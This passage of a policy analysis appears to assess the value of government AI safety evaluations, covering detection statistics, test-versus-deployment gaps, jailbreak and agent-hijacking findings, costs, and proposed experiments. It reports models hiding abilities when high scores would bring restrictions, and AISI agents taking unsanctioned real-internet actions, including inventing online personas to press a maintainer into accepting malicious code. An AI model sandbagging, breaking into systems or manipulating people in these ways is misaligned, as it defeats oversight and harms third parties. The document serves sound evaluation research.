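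Suppose this carelessness raises the chance that a dangerous model causes a catastrophe from 1 percent to 1.1 percent. If f is 0.5, 0.2 percent of all releases are dangerous models that both testers have passed. The extra risk is 0.002 × 0.001, or 2 in a million, which reduces the evaluator's net benefit from 8 to 6 in a million. With shared blind spots, 0.36 percent of releases are dangerous models that both have passed, so the extra risk is 3.6 in a million. The evaluator prevents only 1.6 in a million, so overall it increases the risk by 2 in a million.

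More generally, let h be the proportional increase in the chance of catastrophe after a clean result, which is 0.1 here. Testing adds to risk if

h > a × r × f / (1 − f)

If f is 0.5, testing would do harm only if h were more than 40 percent, but if f is 0.1, the threshold falls to 4.4 percent.

A company may also test less because it expects a public evaluator to catch what it misses. If this raised its chance of missing a danger from 0.4 to 0.5, the risk before the public test would rise from 40 to 50 in a million. The public test would then remove a fifth of that risk, bringing it back to 40 in a million, the same as with no public evaluator.

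False alarms are results that point to a danger that isn't there. If 5 percent of safe models trigger one and someone acts on half of them, about 2.5 percent of releases face a needless delay. The evaluator finds a real danger that the company missed in only 0.2 percent of releases, so it raises about 25 false alarms for each such finding. To subtract these delays from the benefits, both have to be in money. Suppose a needless delay costs $10 million and, purely as a placeholder, a catastrophe costs $100 billion. The value per release, before the evaluator's own budget, is then:

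| | Unrelated blind spots | Shared blind spots |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophes prevented | $800,000 | $160,000 |
| False assurance | −$200,000 | −$360,000 |
| False alarms | −$250,000 | −$250,000 |
| Total | $350,000 | −$450,000 |

The evaluator with shared blind spots makes catastrophes more likely on balance, so putting a higher price on a catastrophe would make the loss from its work larger.

Medicine has some evidence on both problems. *Over-reassurance and undersupport after a ‘false alarm’*, a systematic review, describes women who developed breast cancer after a clear mammogram and said they were slow to seek help partly because they felt reassured. It also cites British research in which women who had a false alarm were distressed for up to three years and were less likely to attend later screenings. Similarly, an AI company might stop listening to an evaluator after a few false alarms,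 which would lower a.

However, over-reassurance may be modest. In the focus groups described in *Understanding of a negative bowel screening result*, people thought that a clear result might delay a visit to the doctor for a while, but not if symptoms persisted. An AI company may not see comparable warning signs before a catastrophe. The focus groups also show only what people expect to do, which may differ from what they would do, so we can't take a value for h from them.

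### What a clean result proves

Suppose testers send a model n prompts, each independently having the same chance q of producing a harmful answer. The chance of seeing no harmful answers is (1 − q)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5 percent and solving for q gives a 95 percent upper bound on the harm rate, which is very close to 3/n. Statisticians call this approximation the rule of three.

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies the rule to widely used safety tests. A model that passes all 520 prompts in one of them, AdvBench, could still give a harmful answer to 0.57 percent of similar prompts, or one in 174. At that rate, a million such prompts from users would produce 5,700 harmful answers. The next table, from Kaur's calculations, shows how often a model would pass a test without giving any harmful answers.

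| True harm rate | 520 prompts | 2,100 prompts | 10,000 prompts | 100,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 59.4% | 12.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 94.9% | 81.1% | 36.8% | 0.0% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.5% | 97.9% | 90.5% | 36.8% |

The largest of the eight test sets that Kaur reviewed has 2,100 prompts. Such tests are useful for common harms, and Kaur objects to critics who call them worthless. But a model that causes a harm once in 10,000 prompts would probably pass even the largest of these tests.

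How much evidence a clean result should provide depends on how bad each of the two possible mistakes would be. If releasing a dangerous model is 100 times as bad as needlessly delaying a safe one, and the model is as likely to be dangerous as safe, a clean result has to cut the odds of danger by a factor of 100 to justify release. Kaur calculates that if a dangerous model has a harm rate of 1 in 1,000 and a safe one has half that rate, meeting this standard takes 9,204 prompts with no harmful response. If both rates are ten times lower, it takes 92,097.

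These figures also assume that each prompt is an independent trial, but test writers often produce many versions of the same few prompts. The formula for Kohli's judges also applies here. If the 520 prompts came in groups of 25 with a correlation of 0.1 within each group, they would be equivalent to about 153 independent prompts, and the upper bound would rise from 0.57 percent to roughly 2 percent.

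Skilled attackers can provide much stronger evidence than a fixed list of prompts. Suppose an expert team would break 90 percent of dangerous models and 10 percent of safe ones. If the team fails, the odds that the model is dangerous fall by a factor of nine. Kaur calculates that a fixed test would need about 4,400 clean prompts to provide as much evidence about a harm with a rate of 1 in 1,000. But if the team would also break 85 percent of safe models, its failure cuts the odds by a factor of only 1.5. Evaluators therefore need to know how often their methods succeed against models known to be dangerous and models known to be safe. They also have to count a team's whole attack as one trial, even if it took 100 prompts, because each prompt builds on the last.

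Tests can also miss failures that nobody thought to look for. Li, Hays and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, developed a way to estimate the chance that the next trial will reveal a new kind of failure. Testers can check the estimate after every trial and stop when it is low enough. In data on AI agents writing software, it took an average of 3,045 sessions to establish that this chance was below 10 percent. Li and colleagues add that no amount of sampling can put an upper limit on expected harm if an event too rare to detect could do unlimited damage.

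Because testing can't rule out rare catastrophes, its effect on risk depends partly on what a company does when the evidence is inconclusive. Weak tests make release more likely if the company releases a model unless testers find a danger, but they make the company more cautious if it adds safeguards unless testers can rule the danger out. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) notes that several companies added safeguards in 2025 when tests could not rule out that new models would help novices make biological weapons.

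### When tests differ from real use

The 3/n bound applies only to the conditions that the testers sampled, and seemingly small changes in those conditions can matter more than the bound. In *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026), the same questions produced different safety scores depending on whether the models chose from a list of answers or wrote their own. On questions that test for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), models looked almost 20 percentage points safer when they wrote their own answers. On questions about social bias, the difference was about 5 points. Gringras attributes the gap to measurement, not to a change in the models, because the two formats need different scoring methods.

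Gringras also tested models inside software that splits a task among several copies of the model, as companies often do with AI agents. This lowered safety scores by an average of 7.3 points, but the effect varied widely. On the sycophancy questions, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored 16.8 points lower with the software than without it, while Meta's Llama 4 scored 18.8 points higher. Gringras concludes that a single combined safety score is not a sound basis for deciding whether to release a model. The study covers everyday problems such as bias and sycophancy, so the effects may differ in size on tests for catastrophic abilities.

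Test prompts also differ from what people really ask. Kaur compared two popular test sets with 9,089 real user queries and found that the test prompts were more than three times as similar to one another as to the queries. Most of those users were not attackers, so this doesn't prove that the tests are unlike real attacks. But someone still has to argue for the link between the test and real use, because these statistics don't establish it.

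Bengio and colleagues call this difference the "evaluation gap". They cite research in which models trained to sound warm had error rates 10 to 30 percentage points higher, with errors such as unsafe medical advice, although their scores on standard tests hardly changed. In another study, attackers got past safeguards by putting harmful requests in the past tense.

The most worrying cause of the gap is that models can sometimes tell when they are being tested. Bengio and colleagues describe experiments in which models did worse on tests of dangerous abilities after being told that high scores would lead to restrictions. Testing with more prompts doesn't help if a model behaves differently whenever it recognizes a test. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) says it is unclear how reliably future systems will recognize well-designed tests.

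A model that hides its abilities would hide them from both the company and the public evaluator, which would raise the risk and make the evaluator less able to reduce it. In the example, suppose this raised the chance that the company misses a danger from 0.4 to 0.8 and lowered the evaluator's chance of finding it to 0.1. The risk before the public test would double to 80 in a million, and the evaluator would remove only 3.2 in a million.

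Clean results also go out of date. Zhang and Esposito estimate that after about five weeks, unexplained changes in the interviewing agent's reliability could be as large as the biggest change they saw from a software update. The estimate is imprecise and comes from one product, but companies also change models and safeguards after public evaluators have tested them.

### Benefits outside the chain

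The formula counts only dangers that an evaluator finds in a particular release, but an evaluator can also influence the earlier steps. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) suggests that companies may invest in stronger protections earlier if they expect an independent review. Suppose this deterrence lowers the chance that a release is dangerous from 1 percent to 0.9 percent. With the other numbers unchanged, the total risk reduction rises from 8 to 11.2 in a million. The evaluator would also find fewer dangers, so it would seem less useful to anyone who judged it by its findings.

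Shared methods can have as large an effect. If a public evaluator's free tools cut the chance that a company misses a danger from 0.4 to 0.36, the total is again 11.2 in a million. This applies to every company that uses the tools, including those the evaluator never tests. *Frontier AI Auditing* adds that testers who work with several companies can spot common problems and pass on what works. What they learn from the most advanced models can also help developers of weaker models prepare for the same risks. But if everyone adopts the same tools, they become more likely to miss the same dangers.

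Calculating risk per release also leaves out the risk before release. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) argues that testing just before release suits products such as cars and toys, which mainly endanger their users, but that an AI model can be dangerous while still inside the company. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Earlier testing could catch some dangers that arise before release, although this break-in happened during a safety test.

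Finally, a test can be useful even if the company ignores the result, because governments can act on it too. If an evaluator finds that a new model can break into hospital networks, officials can warn hospitals and help them fix weak points before criminals get the model. The warning would still be useful when other companies' models reached the same level, including models that no public evaluator had tested. To count this benefit, an analyst would need a second chain that includes the chance that officials act in time and the share of the damage that better defenses prevent.

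## What have public evaluations changed, and what would have happened without them?

The best-documented effects of public AI safety evaluation are fixes to particular products. OpenAI and Anthropic described several in September 2025, in accounts of their voluntary work with CAISI and AISI. There is little reason to doubt that the testers found the flaws and the companies fixed them, because both companies admitted to specific flaws in their own safeguards, even though they had a reason to flatter governments that could regulate them. How long the flaws would have lasted without the testing is much less certain.

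### Flaws that companies fixed

ChatGPT Agent is an OpenAI product that uses websites on a person's behalf. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes two security flaws that CAISI found in ChatGPT Agent after its release. CAISI first thought attackers couldn't exploit the flaws, but then combined them with a way of hijacking the agent, in an attack that worked about half the time. An attacker could have controlled the computer the agent was using and posed as the user on other websites. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

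CAISI's report almost certainly caused this fix, because OpenAI calls the flaws novel and acted as soon as it heard of them. The value of the fix depends on how much later someone else would have found the flaws, and on the expected harm per day until then.

The difficulty of the attack makes it hard to estimate how long the flaws would have stayed hidden and how much harm they would have caused per day. CAISI's team combined expertise in ordinary cybersecurity and in AI agents, which few testers have, so the flaws might have stayed hidden for a long time. But few criminals have that combination either, so the expected harm per day may have been small.

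AISI tested a different part of OpenAI's defenses, the safeguards against biological misuse, from May 2025 through the releases of ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August. It filed more than a dozen detailed reports of weaknesses. In response, OpenAI changed some product settings, corrected how it enforced some policies, and further trained some of its classifiers, the programs that screen conversations for dangerous content.

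Many other people were looking for the same kind of weakness. OpenAI reports more than 5,000 hours of testing in three other campaigns, and work by other outside testers. It does not say how many of AISI's findings these other efforts also found, so AISI's counterfactual contribution is unknown.

OpenAI also gave AISI help that no attacker has, letting it read the reasoning of the models that monitor conversations, try out unreleased safeguards, and work without the system that bans suspicious accounts. This made the testing faster, but OpenAI notes that malicious users would have had much more trouble finding some of the same failures. By the end, developing an attack that worked everywhere set off so many warnings that OpenAI would probably have banned a real attacker before they finished. Fixing a flaw this hard to find prevents less harm than fixing one that any customer could find by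 accident.

Anthropic had CAISI and AISI test its Constitutional Classifiers, which monitor for attempts to get around a model's restrictions. The testers found several kinds of weakness, some before release and some after. According to Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), most of these findings led to patches or better filters. One universal jailbreak led Anthropic to restructure its safeguards to block the whole class of attack.

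The redesign may have been worth more than all the patches, because it also protects against similar attacks that nobody has tried yet. But companies redesign their safeguards regularly, and Anthropic might have made the same change a few months later for other reasons. Anthropic's engineers could probably say whether they had already planned a redesign, but their memories will get less reliable every year.

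Anthropic also pays members of the public to report flaws. It says that these bounty programs produce many varied reports, while specialist teams find subtle problems that take deep technical knowledge to detect. If that is right, the public reported few of the flaws that the government testers found. Anthropic could check by counting how many of those flaws were also reported through the bounty program.

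Anthropic mostly credits the two governments' testers together, which makes it hard to value either one. Suppose AISI and CAISI each found ten flaws that nobody outside the two bodies would have found, and eight were the same. Closing one body would lose only two findings, so each government could reasonably conclude that its own evaluator added little. If both governments then closed their evaluators, they would lose all 12 findings.

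The published evidence is mostly about the repair of safeguards, and gives little support for the idea that public tests stop the release of dangerous models. Neither company mentions delaying or canceling a release because of a government finding. In a UK government press release in December 2025, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, spoke of finding vulnerabilities and fixing them "before they are widely used". That describes some of these cases, but CAISI found the ChatGPT Agent flaws when the product was already on the market.

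### Safeguards that improved over time

AISI's first *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, drew on two years of tests. The time AISI's testers needed to find a universal jailbreak rose from minutes to several hours across model generations, according to Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body*. AISI could still get past the safeguards of every system it tested.

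This is a before-and-after comparison, so AISI's help is only one possible cause of the improvement. Companies were also spending more on safeguards, hiring private testers and learning from real attacks. A later result from OpenAI suggests how much a company can do by itself. On OpenAI's own set of cyber jailbreaks, its Astra model refused 91.5 percent of requests, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, which means the share that got through fell by almost four fifths. OpenAI attributes the gain to new training techniques.

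AISI's testers probably also became more skilled over those two years, and their tools improved. That would have made jailbreaks quicker to find, so the times may understate how much safeguards improved.

Economists who valued better hurricane forecasts could compare progress before and after the government program began. AISI can't do this for jailbreaks because it started measuring safeguards at about the same time it started helping companies improve them. It could compare companies that gave it deep access with companies that didn't, since the trends report found that protection varied widely. But companies that volunteer for deep access are probably also the ones that work hardest on their safeguards.

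### Warnings to people outside the AI companies

Some findings matter more to outsiders than to the model's developer. In April 2026, AISI reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete AISI's simulated attack on a corporate network. The attack has 32 steps and would take a person an estimated 20 hours. The model finished it in three of ten attempts and got through 22 steps on average.

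Two British ministers cited AISI's tests of the model in a public letter that month. Kendall and Jarvis (2026), in *Open letter to businesses on AI cyber threats*, wrote that the model was more capable of attacking computer systems than any AISI had assessed before. They also cited AISI's estimate that such capabilities were doubling every four months, down from every eight. They urged company boards to discuss the threat, obtain a basic security certificate and sign up for free government alerts.

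The ministers might have written the letter even without AISI. Anthropic had announced the model the week before, and the previous evening OpenAI had expanded a program that gives cybersecurity professionals special access to its models. The letter mentions both. But AISI let the ministers rely on a government test instead of a company's description of its own product, and businesses may take a government test more seriously.

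The letter recommended the same precautions as the government's earlier advice, so its benefit depends on how many more businesses took those precautions because of it. The government could have measured this by sending the letter to different businesses at different times. Suppose it had written to 10,000 randomly chosen firms in April and another 10,000 in June. If 3 percent of the first group and 2 percent of the second had signed up for the alerts by the end of May, the letter would have led about 100 firms to sign up by then. To isolate the effect of AISI's findings, the government could have left them out of half the April letters. An experiment with thousands of businesses can detect smaller effects than a study of a few AI companies can.

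The effect of AISI's December 2026 cyber test results on OpenAI is even less certain. Over five months, AISI had built a simulated company network called Zero Energy, with strong defenses and no deliberately planted way in. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra broke into it in all 12 attempts, and GPT-6 Astra did so in all 11 that it completed. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards for these tests, so *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) cautions that the results don't show what the public versions would do.

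AISI said the results supported OpenAI's view that both models had reached its "Critical" level of cyber capability. A model reaches that level if, for example, it can carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets given only a general goal. But the order of events makes it unlikely that AISI caused the rating. OpenAI had already said in August that its own early tests of Astra could not rule out the Critical level. AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra from November 10 to 13, OpenAI published its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) on November 17, and AISI published its results on December 1. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that OpenAI gave the model its Critical rating at launch, two weeks before AISI's announcement.

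OpenAI may have heard AISI's results privately before it published the rating, but it also had evidence from other testers. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the private security firm Irregular, reports that the model solved 39 percent of the firm's hard challenges, up from 17 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol.

A test that confirms a company's rating can still be worth running, because it might have shown that the rating was wrong. This argument is weaker for GPT-6.2 Astra because OpenAI rated it Critical, the highest level. AISI could have found that the rating was too high, but not too low.

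The tests probably mattered more as a warning. On the day AISI published its results, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). The NCSC had reviewed the design of Zero Energy, so AISI's results may well have influenced the timing and urgency of its warning. But the NCSC had reason to issue some warning anyway, because in June the intelligence alliance it belongs to had said that AI could transform cyberattacks within months.

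Announcing a policy alongside an evaluation doesn't show that one caused the other. The Cabinet Office's October 2026 press release, *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks*, announced plans to look at reporting rules for AI incidents and near misses, and to prepare for emergencies involving AI agents. It also said that AISI was evaluating the latest models. By then, several AI companies had reported accidents with their agents, which gave ministers reason enough to act even without the evaluations. Most of the measures were still proposals, so they had not yet reduced any risk.

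The same press release describes pilot projects that found and fixed more than 1,000 possible weaknesses in government computer systems. These projects used AI to search for ordinary security flaws and did not test AI systems for danger, so an estimate of the value of safety evaluation should leave them out.

### Do private testers replace public ones?

In late 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI gave some outside testers much closer access than before. In October, in *An update on independent evaluators*, Anthropic announced that six METR employees would have access similar to that of its own staff. Anthropic can require narrow cuts to their reports but cannot veto them. The next month, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. These groups publish independently, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and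 ask for delays.

These testers may replace much of the public work. The hypothetical evaluator from earlier sections prevented $10 million in expected harm by finding five flaws that nobody else would have found. If embedded testers would find three of those five, the evaluator's counterfactual value falls to $4 million, even though it still finds the same 20 flaws.

Alternatively, public evaluators may have made the new arrangements possible. In 2025, CAISI and AISI showed that outsiders could work with unreleased safeguards and confidential documents and find flaws the companies had missed. OpenAI wrote at the time that it hoped the collaborations would be "promising models for the field". If the embedded testers would have arrived a year later without this example, the public evaluator deserves credit for the three flaws those testers find in that year, and its value for the year is again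 $10 million.

Both readings can be true because they apply to different questions. The $10 million figure is right for judging whether past public spending was worthwhile. A legislature deciding on next year's budget should use the $4 million figure, because the embedded testers will be there whether or not it funds public evaluation. That may not hold if the companies keep the testers only because public evaluators exist, for instance to avoid mandatory testing.

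The accidents of 2026 could also explain the new access. Before Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR, it had reported three incidents in which its models got into real computer systems without permission, and had planned an independent review by METR. It might have given METR access even if no government had tested its models. Internal documents could help settle this. If the new agreements copy their terms on access and publication from the companies' agreements with CAISI and AISI, public evaluations probably contributed to the new access.

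METR and AISI are both public evaluators, so the value of public evaluation as a whole doesn't fall if METR finds a flaw that AISI would otherwise have found. British taxpayers may save money, however.

Government testers can also draw on secret knowledge of weapons and of other countries' hackers, and they can brief ministers directly. Embedded testers can't easily do either. Companies can stop inviting either kind of tester, but a government can pass a law that requires access.

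### What the tests cost

The models cost little to run in these tests. GPT-6.2 Astra's median successful attack on Zero Energy cost $168, so the 12 attempts probably cost about $2,000 in total. The staff time to build the network cost far more. If eight specialists (the number is a guess) worked on it for five months at $350,000 a year, IFP's estimate for a technical employee at CAISI, their time cost about $1.2 million. AISI can reuse the network to test other models, but it may not stay useful for long, because two models have already beaten it in every attempt they finished.

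Companies also spend time on public tests. OpenAI's engineers built special configurations for AISI and met its testers about once a week for several months. Anthropic's staff communicated with government testers every day during critical periods. If four engineers whose time is worth $1 million a year each spent a quarter of it on such work for four months, the company's cost would be about $330,000, which no public evaluator's budget includes.

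Deep access also creates a security risk, because it gives more people unprotected models and details of how the safeguards work, which a thief could steal from an evaluator instead of the company. Delays can do harm too, as in the earlier example of false alarms, but the companies' accounts contain no evidence of how often public tests cause delays.

### Accidents during tests

AISI had a serious accident of its own in July 2026. It ran a hacking exercise 122 times with several models, and in ten of the runs, agents took unsanctioned action on the real internet. AISI's *Incident Report* lists 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project. It invented several people online and used them to press the project's maintainer to accept the code, but the maintainer refused.

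The agents were trying to complete the exercise, and AISI's choices had made such behavior more likely. It had given them open internet access and switched off the filters that normally block cyberattacks. In some runs, faulty instructions had also led the agents to believe they couldn't succeed within the rules. Nobody was watching the runs as they happened. AISI's security team noticed unusual traffic on July 28, three days after the behavior began, and stopped the tests within an hour.

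AISI has found no evidence of real-world harm, but the expected harm was above zero. AISI admits that in several cases the difference between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance. If the maintainer had a 2 percent chance of accepting the code, and the code would then have caused $25 million in damage, the expected harm would be $500,000, a twentieth of the hypothetical evaluator's annual budget.

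Nine of the 43 runs with Mythos 5, or 21 percent, involved unsanctioned actions. The rate of such behavior is hard to estimate from these runs because they were not independent. One agent left accounts and instructions online that later agents found and used. Each additional run of this kind could therefore have made later runs more dangerous.

AISI fairly argues that it exists to uncover exactly this kind of behavior, but it didn't need an open internet connection to find it. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) describes a September test that was entirely simulated. None of the model's actions could reach the real world, and AISI still found unsanctioned attacks. However, AISI might not have thought to run this test if it and the companies had not just had accidents.

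Accidents also happened in tests that companies ran. Martin (2026) reports in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems during security evaluations over the summer. Most got in by basic means, such as reusing exposed passwords and keys. The OpenAI agent that broke into Hugging Face accessed four other public services in the same test, according to Jungco's *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Took 19 Unauthorised Actions During UK Cyber Tests*. In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* reported that Claude had also taken unintended actions on real public websites.

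Displacement applies to accidents as well as findings. If a company would otherwise have run the same hacking exercise with the same open internet connection, AISI's accident added nothing to the total risk. If AISI's test was extra, all of its expected harm counts against AISI. Public testing could even reduce accidents by replacing company tests that have weaker controls, or by spreading safer methods. Since July, AISI has been restricting internet access in its hacking exercises and introducing monitoring that can block dangerous actions as they happen. Other testers can copy these measures, but AISI should not get much credit for solving a problem its own tests helped create.

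### Records that would show the effect

Much of this uncertainty comes from missing records. Companies and evaluators could supply them by following Link and Scott's advice to collect data as events happen. The next table uses three invented flaws in a model released on March 1 to show what they could learn by logging each finding and the tests the company had planned anyway. The example assumes that each flaw causes $10,000 a day in expected harm until the company fixes it, and that the company fixes each flaw on the day it learns of it.

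| Flaw | Public evaluator reports it | Company would have fixed it anyway | Days of harm prevented | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | February 1 | February 10, after its own test | 0 | $0 |
| B | February 5 | April 1, after another tester's report | 31 | $310,000 |
| C | February 20 | September 1, when a new model replaces this one | 184 | $1,840,000 |

An annual review would list all three as flaws that the evaluator found and the company fixed before release. But finding the first has no value beyond the cost of the company's own test, while finding the third accounts for 86 percent of the total value. The company can look up the date for flaw A in its test plan. To estimate the date for flaw B, it could keep a copy of the unrepaired model, give it to another tester who doesn't know what the evaluator found, and record when the same flaw turns up.

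Judging whether an evaluation changed a release decision requires a different record, because a company can always say afterward that it would have been careful anyway. Its published safety policy usually won't show whether that is true. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored 12 companies' policies on 65 criteria adapted from other high-risk industries. The median score was 18 percent, and the highest was 34 percent. Many of the policies say that a company "may consider" a step such as pausing development. Stelling and colleagues conclude that commitments this vague make it hard to predict what companies will do.

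A company could instead deposit its release plan with an outside party before it sees the public test results. The plan would give the date, the safeguards, and the company's own test results so far. Suppose a company does this for 12 releases. The public evaluator reports a danger in six, and the company then changes its plan for three of those six and for one of the six that passed. The danger reports then seem to have changed the plans for about a third of the models they covered (3/6 − 1/6 = 1/3). Twelve releases are too few for a precise estimate, and a company might deposit a careless plan to please the evaluator or a careful one to show that it needs no help. The plans would still be better evidence than anyone's memory of what the company had intended to do.

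### Experiments with access and planted flaws

Differences in when companies give evaluators access could also provide evidence. AISI expanded its partnership with Google DeepMind in December 2025 and announced one with Microsoft in May 2026. If Microsoft's safeguards began improving faster after May while other companies' safeguards kept improving at their earlier pace, that would be some evidence that AISI helped. However, companies choose when to join, and may join just as they start spending more on safety.

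A lottery would remove that problem. There are too few companies to divide at random, but one company could divide up its safeguards. Suppose it has 40, such as filters for different languages and types of request. A lottery picks 20 for the public evaluator to test first. The company fixes what the evaluator finds, and a third team counts the flaws that remain in all 40. The evaluator then tests the other 20, so every safeguard still gets a public test before release.

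This experiment would need to be fairly large. Suppose the third team finds an average of 1.5 flaws in the safeguards that the evaluator has tested and 2.0 in the others, with a standard deviation of 1 in each group. The standard error of the difference is

√(1/20 + 1/20) = 0.32

so the difference of 0.5 is only 1.6 standard errors and could easily be chance. With 100 safeguards, it would be 2.5 standard errors, which is fairly strong evidence. Engineers may also apply what they learn from one safeguard to the others, which would improve both groups and make the evaluator's effect look smaller than it is.

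Planting flaws in a model would show how much a public evaluator adds to the company's own search. AISI has used a related method, an auditing game, in which one team hides a problem in some of the models and another team tries to find it. The game compared ten ways of detecting models that hide their abilities. For example, if a neutral team planted 40 flaws in a copy of a model, the company might find 24 and the public evaluator 20, including eight of the 16 that the company missed. The evaluator would then have found half of the missed flaws, so f in the earlier detection formula would be 0.5. With only 16 missed flaws, the 95 percent confidence interval for f runs from about 0.25 to 0.75, which would put the risk reduction in the earlier example between 4 and 12 in a million. Real flaws may also be harder to find than planted ones.

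Independent retests could separate the possible causes of the improvement in AISI's trends report. The same attackers would try to break three versions of a company's safeguards in random order: the old version, the new one, and the new one without the changes that came from AISI's findings. If breaking them took 10 minutes, seven hours and five hours respectively, AISI's findings would have added two hours to what the company's other work had achieved. The company might have made some of the same changes later without AISI, so anyone interpreting the retest would also need the log of what it had planned.

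### Who would carry out such a study?

All the accounts of AISI's effects described so far come from AISI, ministers, the companies it tests or journalists reporting on them. Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which AISI belonged to before moving to the Cabinet Office, has rules for getting more independent evidence. In a February 2025 strategy, DSIT (2025) promised to list all its evaluations on a public register and to spend roughly 1 to 10 percent of a program's budget on evaluating it. Programs that need approval from its investment committee, which have total budgets above £40 million, are supposed to have a steering group that can challenge the evaluation.

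It is unclear whether DSIT ever published such an evaluation of AISI. In December 2025, Kendall (2025), then the science secretary, wrote to a parliamentary committee about how her department would measure success. Under the heading of trust in technology, she described plans to assess Britain's online safety law and its cybersecurity bill, but not AISI. She also cited an estimate that each £1 of public research spending eventually produces £8 in net economic benefits. That ratio is not a suitable basis for valuing AISI's £66 million a year, because it is an average for civil research across the whole economy and concerns growth, not preventing disasters.

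An evaluation could cost between £660,000 and £6.6 million a year, or 1 to 10 percent of AISI's annual budget. That should be enough to keep the logs and run at least some of the experiments. Getting companies to take part may be harder than finding the money, since the records would show how often their testers had missed something. An outside research team could keep the records confidential and publish only combined totals for several companies.

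## How much catastrophic risk could evaluation remove?

AI has not yet caused a catastrophe, so nobody can compare the number of catastrophes with and without evaluation. Researchers instead estimate the risk by asking experts or modeling how the harm would happen. The studies below don't isolate the effect of evaluation, but some estimate how much risk AI adds, which is the most risk that evaluation could remove.

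### Asking experts

Expert elicitation is a structured way of collecting probability estimates from experts or skilled forecasters. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) notes that the US nuclear regulator uses it to estimate the risks of power plants. Many studies follow the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and then answer again. Anonymity makes it easier to disagree with a famous colleague, and the second round clears up disagreements that came from misreading the question. Organizers often report the median answer, which a few extreme answers can't move much.

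The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* describes a 2025 survey of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters (people with an excellent record of predicting world events). Respondents estimated the chance that humans would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028, and how AI would change that chance.

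| Situation | Median expert's estimate for the year |
|---|---|
| No conditions | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards and DNA screening | 0.4% |

The last row assumes that the most advanced models stay proprietary and have protections against jailbreaks, and that major economies require DNA synthesis companies to screen customers and orders. In the influenza scenario, AI adds 0.95 percentage points to the yearly risk, and these measures together remove 0.85 of those points.

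### Why evaluation can't take credit for the drop

Evaluation isn't one of those measures, although it can make some of them work better or prompt someone to adopt them. A DNA company can screen its orders whether or not anyone has tested an AI model. Suppose that half of the drop comes from the safeguards on AI models, that testing accounts for a fifth of what those safeguards achieve, and that a quarter of this would not have happened without the public evaluator. The evaluator's share is then

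0.85 × 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.02 percentage points

or about 1 in 4,700 a year. The quarter matches the hypothetical evaluator that found five flaws nobody else would have found out of a total of 20, and the other two shares are guesses. The survey has no data on any of the three.

The 0.85 points may not be the effect of the measures either. A conditional forecast is the risk someone expects after learning that a condition holds, and the condition may also be evidence about other things that affect the risk. Suppose governments are equally likely to be careful or careless about biology in general. The yearly risk is 0.6 percent if they are careful and 1.4 percent if they are careless. Careful governments have an 80 percent chance of requiring DNA screening, and careless ones have a 20 percent chance. Even if screening does nothing, a sensible forecaster will put the risk at 0.76 percent with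 screening and 1.24 percent without it, because careful governments are more likely to require screening.

Later results also suggest caution. OpenAI's o3 model matched a top team on the virology test by April 2025, though most participants had not expected this until after 2030. Taken at face value, the forecast implied that the risk had risen to 1.5 percent. But Parry, Williams and colleagues report in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* that when the institute later surveyed a different panel, the median was again 0.3 percent, even under a broader definition that included outbreaks causing $1 trillion in damage. The comparison is rough because the panels differed, but it gives little support to the idea that passing the test multiplies the risk by five.

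It would be better to ask forecasters to estimate the risk if a random draw closed AISI next year, and the risk if the draw left it open. The draw would carry no information about how careful governments are, so any difference between the two answers would be the forecasters' estimate of AISI's effect. They might still struggle to answer, because few people can tell a risk of 0.40 percent from one of 0.42 percent. Questions about the separate steps would probably work better, such as how many weaknesses AISI would find and how soon someone else would find them.

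### What experts think of audits and other measures

In January and February 2025, Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar surveyed 24 US-based experts in AI technology and policy for *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI* (2026), a study for the think tank RAND. The experts assessed 11 kinds of legal and policy measures that might lead developers to reduce the chance of a catastrophe. They were unsure whether most of these were desirable or feasible, and became more skeptical about feasibility over the survey's three rounds.

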